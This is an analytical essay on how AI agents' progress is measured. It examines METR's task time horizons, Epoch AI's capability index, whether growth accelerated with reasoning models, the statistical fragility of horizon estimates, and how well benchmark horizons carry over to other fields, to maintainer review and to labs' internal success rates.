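Neither method can show whether a change in the growth rate comes from the models or from the scale used to measure them. Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI systems. If an agent's skill improved at a constant rate, its horizon would therefore grow unusually fast across this range. The best models' horizons crossed the range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is when the chart steepens most, so the scale may exaggerate the burst of growth in 2024. But on Fithian's account, growth should have slowed again once horizons passed half an hour, because beyond that point difficulty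 rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. The horizon still doubled about every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, both of which are past the 30-minute mark, so the scale does not readily explain the speed of growth in 2025.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A change in the growth rate is more convincing when it appears in several independent measures, not just in METR's chart. A single benchmark is poor at showing such a change because it covers a narrow range of ability. Models score near zero for a year or two, improve quickly and then approach 100%, after which the benchmark can no longer distinguish them. A capability index combines many benchmarks, so the harder ones can still distinguish models once scores on the easier ones approach 100%.

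The best known is described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), by a research group that tracks trends in AI. Unlike the time horizon, it uses item response theory in the usual way, inferring the difficulty of each test from the models' own results. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built on the ECI's scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

In this formula, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For a question with a = 1 and b = 0, a model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance, and a model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance. If the question is harder, with b = 2, these chances fall to 12% and 50%.

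The abilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown beforehand, so a program starts with guesses and adjusts them together until the predicted results are as close as possible to the real ones. A 2023 model and a 2026 model with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that were tested on both sets of questions.

The result has no natural unit, so Epoch AI scales the mathematics index to match the ECI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The ECI applies the same approach to scores on whole benchmarks in many fields. Epoch AI has since moved the ECI to a Bayesian model, which computes a range of plausible values for every quantity instead of a single best fit. Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

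METR's own index, the MCI, is part of the November update and is of the same general type. An index of this kind can show that progress has sped up, but not how much more work a model can do, because a ten-point gain has no fixed equivalent in hours or money. Even saying that progress is "twice as fast" assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom.

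### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the hidden-data test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Because a model can get some WeirdML answers right by guessing and no model can reach 100% on certain tasks, Epoch AI rescales each WeirdML score so that guessing counts as 0 and the highest achievable result as 1.

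For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models (those that generate intermediate steps before answering) and one for all others, which allows both a sudden jump and a new slope when reasoning models arrive. A third was a line with a possible bend, selected by BIC. The other five were curves that steepen continuously, the most extreme of which was a hyperbola.

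The researchers tested how well each curve predicted later data from earlier data. For METR's horizons, they first fitted every curve to models up to January 2024 and predicted the horizons of later models. They then added the later models one at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again after each addition. Their main score was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff. They also checked whether removing single models or blocks of data would put a different curve first.

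They also repeated the analysis with four versions of the data. One included only models that set a new record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values so that periods with many releases would not automatically count for more. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models had. However, several continuously steepening curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the researchers do not commit to a precise growth rate.

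WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in recent training. The exception may therefore mean that the faster pace is confined to the kinds of work developers have trained their models hardest on. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change of slope.

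The three measures that sped up are also not independent of each other, because all of them lean toward programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The study also cannot isolate reasoning as the cause. Developers expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more computation on each answer within the same few months, and any of these changes would produce a break at about the same date.

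### A steeper line, a single jump or a rising rate

The measurements are consistent with three accounts. Time horizons may have made a lasting shift to faster exponential growth, they may have jumped once and then resumed growing at the old pace, or the growth rate itself may be rising.

The single-jump explanation is the easiest to check because it implies that horizons would go back to doubling every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. At the old pace, the frontier would have reached about eight hours by November 2026, but GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours. The two measurements come from different task suites, but changing suites raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, and the gap here is fivefold. Horizons may still have grown in a series of jumps, one for each major advance in training, which would look much like a steeper line on a chart with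 this few models.

It is much harder to tell whether time horizons are now growing at a faster constant rate or whether the growth rate itself is still rising. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of Time Horizon 1.1, estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, then fits four curves to ability over time. One is a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, two can steepen, and one levels off. All four fit about equally well. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own result.

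The curves are similar over the past but diverge quickly afterwards. The straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years in mid-2032 on average, the simplest steepening curve reaches it at the end of 2029, and the levelling curve almost never does. The reanalysis also included a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the initial assumptions. Adding the older models produced a visible kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve fit well. This favors a change of pace around 2024 over a gradual steepening since 2019.

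The best evidence that the pace is still increasing comes from inside one company, Anthropic. In early November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that used the company's own capability index, the AECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the 1.9-fold acceleration and says METR was unsure of the cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's broader estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That earlier period is already in the fast part of METR's horizon chart, so this would be a second acceleration.

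dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of the AECI data and found that it was also consistent with a large jump when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the previous one. The jump alone does not explain the data, but including it makes the lasting increase in pace smaller. Outsiders cannot tell which reading is right because METR was not allowed to publish most of the underlying figures. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, nevertheless brought their forecasts for fully automated AI research forward to 2027, largely because of METR's assessment.

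The time horizons of public models do not yet show a second acceleration of that size. If the doubling time had fallen from 131 days to about 65 in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3-hour horizon would have grown to around 250 hours by November 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is less than a sixth of that and implies a doubling time of about four months or slightly less. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's index includes unreleased models and GPT-6 Astra may not have had the longest horizon of any public model. Still, for agents that outsiders can test, a steady doubling every three and a half to four and a half months fits the record since 2024.

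## How far can the horizon figures be trusted?

The growth rate of task horizons is easier to trust than any single horizon estimate, because an error can change the doubling time only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones. Most of the known problems affect the individual estimates more than the growth rate.

### Uncertain human times

When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the confidence intervals around the horizons widened by only 14%, because random errors on individual tasks largely cancel out.

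An error that shifts every horizon in the same direction matters more. People work at very different speeds, and if METR's testers as a group were as far from typical as individual testers are from one another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's horizon of 3.6 hours could then be 1.6 or 8.3 hours. In a note for METR, Barry found nearly the same spread between testers, a factor of about 2.2 for one standard deviation.

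METR leaves out failed human attempts, which probably makes its horizons too short. ErnestScribbler found that counting them raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

For the best agents, random errors in task length have the opposite effect and tend to raise the horizon. Some tasks rank among the longest only because METR overestimated them, so the longest recorded times tend to be too high. Barry tried to correct for this with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizons change and extrapolates back to zero noise. The correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% but made little difference to models older than Opus 4.5. Barry warns against relying on the exact figure. Adding as much noise as the task lengths already had left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others. A cruder check, capping every task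 length at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but an untested bias could matter more: the harder tasks may have had stronger testers. If the testers on the longest tasks worked 1.5 times as fast as the others, Opus 4.6's true horizon would be 18 hours instead of 12, and the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 2.9 months instead of 3.3.

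### Few long tasks

METR has few long tasks because they are expensive. Kwa, commenting on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), said that METR made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars and had already spent over $150,000. METR pays testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee (2026) estimates in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part.

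The shortage makes the newest results fragile. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an early estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 to 8 or 20 hours.

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, while most other models' horizons change by 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop comes from four RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.5 passed 0 to 50% of its runs on each, and Opus 4.6 passed 86 to 100%. Leaked answers could explain the jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimization problems elsewhere. Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

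Results on easy tasks can also distort the estimate. Barry rescored Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and there are too few very long tasks to constrain the curve at that end, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

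The table shows how much such choices matter for Opus 4.6. The last column gives the doubling time over the year since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming the older model's horizon stays at one hour.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's published figure | 12 hours | 3.3 months |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours | 3.8 months |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7.6 hours | 4.1 months |
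| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 4.2 months |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5.3 hours | 5.0 months |

The horizon falls by more than half from the top row to the bottom, but the doubling time lengthens by only half. METR's confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours already accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, and even the lowest horizon figure is at the edge of that interval. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a review of forecasts made in January 2026, METR researcher Cotra (2026) does not take the 12-hour figure literally because the longest tasks are few and their human times are often guesses. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November ease the shortage, but they rely even more on estimated times.

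### The shape of the curve

Barry compared METR's logistic curve with the alternatives by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting each agent's results on it. METR's curve with one slope shared by all agents was the most accurate, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each agent adds more noise than information. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 8.4 hours. The alternatives often raise 80% horizons and sometimes double them.

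Drew Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope but dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They used results from all 26 AI systems to fit a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. Their two models predicted unseen task families better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

Much of the improvement comes from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, within the range where longer tasks are barely harder. The correction moves some of these horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are almost the same. The correction therefore changes the shape of the trend around the GPT-4 era much more than it changes the recent pace.

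Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours, where the older suite ends. If week-long tasks are barely harder than day-long ones, horizons will rise sharply with little gain in skill, and checks based on a straight line would miss this.

### Tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR's curve gives the success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length, while users face a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on typical half-hour tasks, 95% on easy ones and 35% on hard ones. If the three kinds are equally common, its overall success rate on half-hour tasks is 70%, so its 80% horizon is shorter than half an hour.

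Barry replied that part of this apparent variation is error in METR's time estimates. Barry had heard that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. A task looks unusually easy for its length if its time was overestimated, and unusually hard if it was underestimated. Barry also expects METR's standard curve to be close to the average over easy and hard tasks, because METR fits it to all their results together.

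A result in Barry's note for METR supports the reply. A local smoothing method, which does not assume a logistic curve, gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, about the same as METR's figure. METR's figure is therefore unlikely to be overstated tenfold for its own tasks, though this could be different for work that varies more in difficulty.

Even if Moss is right, the doubling time would not change, because all 80% horizons would shrink by about the same factor. Moss estimates that the correction would delay forecasts by at most about a year. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 12 to 14 months at the recent pace.

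### Does an agent have a half-life?

A 50% horizon does not indicate how reliable an agent is on much shorter tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate on a task of t minutes is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent that has already worked through three hours of a task without failing has the same chance of surviving the next hour as it had of surviving the first.

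Forethought's web edition of the paper gives a reason to expect this pattern. If a task is a chain of steps, and a mistake at any step can ruin the result, the success rate for the whole task is the product of the success rates for each step. Doubling the number of steps therefore squares the task's success rate.

Hamilton (2026) tested a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve from survival analysis:

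S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

This is Ord's model when κ is 1. If κ is lower, the risk of failure per minute (the hazard rate) falls as the task goes on. According to Zhao's later review, Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

In February 2026, Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If an agent's hazard rate falls during a task, the agent does better on long tasks and worse on short ones than the half-life model predicts for the same 50% horizon.

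### What repeated runs can show

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve alone cannot show whether the risk falls during a task, because the same curve can arise when the risk stays constant within each task but differs between tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and half have a half-life of 10 hours. The agent succeeds at 59% of one-hour tasks, 47% of two-hour tasks and 41% of three-hour tasks. These averages alone would suggest that the agent has a 59% chance of getting through the first hour without failing, a 79% chance for the second and an 89% chance for the third. The agent appears to become less likely to fail as it works, although its hourly risk of failure is constant on every task. This happens because most of the successes at longer lengths come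 from the tasks with the 10-hour half-life.

Zhao shows that whenever the slope b of METR's logistic curve is below 1, falling, constant and rising risks of failure within a task can all produce exactly the same curve. The slope is below 1 when an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon. More tasks and more precise human times would not resolve this ambiguity.

Running each task more than once can help. If the risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry as much total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed equals the chance that the long run succeeds. If risk falls over time, two fresh starts are more dangerous than one long run. If it rises, they are safer. Zhao writes the chance that two runs both succeed as

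S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

where k plays the role of κ within a single task. A constant risk gives 1/k = 1, and a falling risk gives a larger value.

Zhao applied the test to METR's published runs, more than 41,000 from the original suite and 24,000 from Time Horizon 1.1. No model's 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1, so Zhao found no evidence that risk falls during a task. For all five frontier models in the original suite, the intervals lay entirely below 1, even when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches, which suggests that risk rises.

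Results from the newer suite are less clear. Three of the five frontier models with enough data gave the same result, but when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten frontier models had an interval entirely below 1. The method also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task, which METR's data cannot confirm. Without that assumption, the result may mean only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time. Testing the same task at several lengths could distinguish between the two explanations.

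The repeated runs also show that an agent's failures are fairly predictable. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of agent-task pairs gave the same result on every run, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and success rates followed the fitted curve. An agent that has succeeded at a task is therefore more likely to succeed at it again than its average success rate suggests. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for succeeding four times out of four is about 2.3 times shorter than for succeeding once. With a constant half-life, it would be four times shorter.

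### The 99% horizon

These disagreements have little effect on the 50% horizon but a large effect at high reliability. The GPT-5 result from the original suite, with a horizon of 137 minutes, shows how large. With a constant half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time is

t = 137 × log₂(1/0.99) = 137 × 0.0145 ≈ 2 minutes

On METR's curve, with b = 0.81, it is

t = 137 × (1/0.99 − 1)^(1/0.81) = 137 × 0.0034 ≈ 0.47 minutes, or 28 seconds

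The table adds a Weibull curve with κ = 0.7, which is within Hamilton's range for the best models.

| Success rate | Constant half-life | Weibull curve, κ = 0.7 | METR's curve, b = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 minutes | 19 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 27 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 10% | 7.6 hours | 13 hours | 34 hours |

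A small change in slope can affect the horizon as much as the choice of curve. The value of 0.81 comes from horizons METR published before March 2026, while its fitting mistake was still making every curve too shallow. Zhao selected and weighted the tasks somewhat differently, and estimates b at 1.11 for GPT-5 on the original suite. That slope would raise the 99% horizon on METR's curve to 2.2 minutes, slightly more than the half-life model gives.

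If the slope is the same for every model, the 99% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and doubles at the same pace. If slopes change over time, the two horizons grow at different rates. An increase in the slope b from 0.81 to 1.11 would more than quadruple the 99% horizon without changing the 50% horizon. A forecast of when agents will do day-long tasks with 99% reliability therefore depends on a slope that METR's data do not determine precisely.

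People also fail long tasks, so a fixed success rate may be the wrong standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines the horizon as the longest task at which an agent is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

The measure is extremely unstable because it depends on where two gently sloping curves cross. If people have a horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 0.5, and an agent has a horizon of 300 minutes and a slope of 0.7, the curves cross at about 100 hours. Lowering the agent's slope to 0.6 moves the crossing to about 2,000 hours. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a horizon of roughly 840,000 years. The measure's inventor conceded that the horizons are sensitive to the human data, but replied that a stronger human baseline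 only moves the estimated date of human-level performance from early to late 2026. This instability makes the 1.9-month doubling time weak evidence that METR understates the pace.

### Does capability have a natural scale?

Lewis's *General capability* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which better statistics would not remove. A claim of exponential growth compares ratios, which make sense only on a scale with a true zero. Celsius has no true zero, so two degrees is not twice as hot as one. A claim that progress has sped up needs only a scale with equal steps, but Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has even those. A higher score usually means a better model, but does not show how much better.

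The distances between models on the ECI, for example, depend on the curve that Epoch AI assumes. For a benchmark with a standard slope, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. A different curve could fit the scores equally well and space the models differently. Lewis considers this a minor problem because the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

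A more serious problem is that researchers design and choose benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the models. Lewis suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons may come from a shared flaw of this kind. If so, the agreement between the two measures is not independent evidence of a real acceleration.

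Lewis also argues that the time horizon is roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on METR's tasks. The steep horizon chart and the nearly straight ECI chart would then show the same progress on different axes. If hours were the right unit of capability, the increase from about 5 hours (Opus 4.5) to 12 (Opus 4.6) would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian supports this argument. They estimated each system's ability on a scale with no natural unit, and after rescaling, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

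However, the horizon can be useful without measuring capability. Hours of human work have a true zero and equal steps, so it is meaningful to say that the length of the test tasks agents complete has doubled. An employer can use that information without deciding how intelligent the agent is. Lewis's objection applies to the further claim that AI is becoming exponentially more capable.

A doubling can also have a fixed meaning in terms of odds. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats an attempt at a task as a contest between the agent and the task, with the task's length as its strength. In this model, the odds that the agent wins equal the ratio of the two strengths, which is the agent's horizon h divided by the task's length t. This is METR's curve with b = 1. Doubling an agent's horizon then doubles its odds of success on every task, regardless of the task's length. Lewis accepts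 that such a scale is valid for winning contests, but denies that the odds of solving test tasks measure skill at programming in general. Even on METR's tasks, the rule fails between 2 and 30 minutes.

An abrupt change of pace is also less sensitive to the choice of axis than Lewis's argument might suggest. If progress suddenly becomes twice as fast on one scale, it does so on every scale that converts smoothly into it, because the conversion stretches the line equally just before and just after the break. A different axis can, however, straighten a gradual bend. Distinguishing an abrupt change from a gradual one requires many models released close together, and METR's chart has only a handful on either side of 2024.

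## Do longer horizons carry over to other fields and to real work?

METR's horizons come from self-contained software tasks that a program can grade. In other work, agents may have shorter horizons, and those horizons may also grow more slowly. A shorter horizon that grows at the same rate only delays the trend. For example, if agents' horizon for some kind of work is an eighth of METR's figure and both double every four months, agents reach any given task length in that work one year (three doublings) later. Slower growth is a bigger problem for forecasts because the gap widens every year.

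### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares nine benchmarks, mostly using scores published by other groups. It uses the same logistic curve as METR's main study, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Many benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which is too little to estimate both a horizon and a slope. In those cases METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, where doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. When METR tested this shortcut on its own tasks, the result was usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two.

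The human times are often rough. For OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate desktop programs, METR used the lengths of recorded demonstrations. For the AIME, an American mathematics contest, it estimated how a test-taker should divide three hours among 15 questions.

| Field | Benchmarks | 50% horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | METR's own suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, AIME, GPQA | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
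| Operating websites and desktop programs | WebArena, OSWorld | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | no meaningful horizon | – |

METR's software tasks are in the middle of the first group, so neither their horizons nor their growth rate is unusual among intellectual tasks. Horizons for computer use are much shorter but grow at about the same rate. If horizons double every four months, one that is 50 times shorter is nearly two years behind, which matches METR's own estimate of the lag. Poor tools may cause part of the lag. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of failures in a sample to inaccurate mouse clicks, although this might not explain the equally weak results on WebArena.

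Driving is the clearest case of slower growth. METR used the time a car drives between failures, which increased by only about 0.6 doublings a year. But METR did not find growth that was clearly slower than exponential in any field.

The nine benchmarks are not a representative sample of human work. Researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can train on similar ones. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks barely test. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

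### Where length is a poor guide to difficulty

A horizon means little unless longer tasks are harder, so METR excluded benchmarks where, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length divided the odds of success by less than 1.28.

The length of a video is a weak guide to how hard questions about it are. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this would be a poor measure of the model's ability. METR suspected that long stretches of irrelevant footage were hiding the effect of length, so it ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, whose creators had marked the relevant segments. The length of those segments also made little or no difference. Answering a question about a two-hour film may take no more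 steps than answering one about a short clip, because both may require only a few observations.

A job's price can also be a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed at it. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with known fees, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the time humans need predicts the results of weaker models but hardly those of the strongest. For such tests, METR considers a plain percentage score more informative than a time horizon.

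### When people grade the work

METR found in its original time horizon paper that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its suite. Automatic grading misses another weakness, because the grading program checks only what its author thought to test. METR measured this effect using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, in which an agent's code change counts as correct if it passes a set of tests.

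METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. METR did not tell them who had written each change. Maintainers can disagree about good code too, so they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the agents' approval rates by this figure, so 34% approval would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

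Some of the rejected code was merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke other parts of the program or did not fix the original problem. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults.

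Tests can also be too strict and reject valid solutions. OpenAI warns that this can happen with tests from open-source projects, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. In METR's small check of changes that had failed the tests, overly strict tests mattered for only one of 27 problems.

The same reviews produce much shorter horizons than the tests do:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
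|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths, so the individual figures are unstable. GPT-5's twentyfold drop is partly due to its code quality, which is well below that of the Anthropic models. A horizon based on whether code passes tests can be several times longer than one based on whether a maintainer would accept the work, and this general pattern is much more reliable than any single ratio.

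### Tasks that call for judgment

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that no program can grade reliably. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments, and METR compared their ratings with people's. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than humans at rating arguments.

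Models have improved at designing evaluations, however. METR describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below" it. The bar is evidently lower than what METR's researchers would want to use. These verbal grades also have no fixed distance between them, so readers can see progress but can't tell whether it is slower than in coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

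METR (2026) saw a similar split when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used a set of rated conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model quickly, which again tests both judgment and work with a measurable result.

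Reinforcement learning is a plausible explanation. It works best when a program can score thousands of attempts, and it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. If this explanation is right, METR's software horizons measure agents in the area where training has helped them most.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe agents doing real work because their own researchers use them all day. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

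On 18 November, OpenAI published success rates in a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). The rates are lower than the word "intern" might suggest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The first two rows below come from OpenAI's figures. The rest come from fitting METR's logistic curve through the two bands, using their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as typical task lengths.

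| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided | 23% | 46% |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks completed unaided | 13% | 35% |
| Slope b of the fitted curve | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizons are close to the range of the data, but the 80% horizons lie far below it and depend entirely on the shape of the curve.

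Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that people remain central to AI development. OpenAI wrote in its September report that its staff still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

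A horizon of 2.2 hours is about 18 times shorter than the working week that METR's new suite gives for GPT-6 Astra. But the two figures may count human time differently, because METR's times are for newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may be for a researcher who knows the code. On the repairs to METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, 2.2 hours of an insider's work would take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours. Familiarity with the project could therefore explain a large part of the gap, or conceivably all of it, although METR's ratio comes from only a few repairs.

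The shorter horizon is still the relevant one for an employer who could give the work to experienced staff, because this explanation does not make agents more useful to that employer.

### Naam's factor of 33

Naam quantifies the gap between benchmark extrapolations and the records of OpenAI and Google. Naam first converts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) into an 80% horizon, using the past relationship between ECI scores and METR's results. Naam then estimates the task length at which a company's own records imply 80% success, and divides the first figure by the second.

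For the companies' own models, the horizon predicted from the benchmarks is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam also compares the internal horizons with that of the best model available on 1 September 2026, whose predicted 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which raises the ratios to 133 and 177. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the fitted curve above, so Naam's reading of the internal data looks reasonable.

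The benchmark figure in the ratio, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, is less well supported because METR never measured it. METR measured an 80% horizon of just over one hour for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from there, they would have reached about four hours by September, and the ratio to OpenAI's 12 minutes would be about 20 instead of 133.

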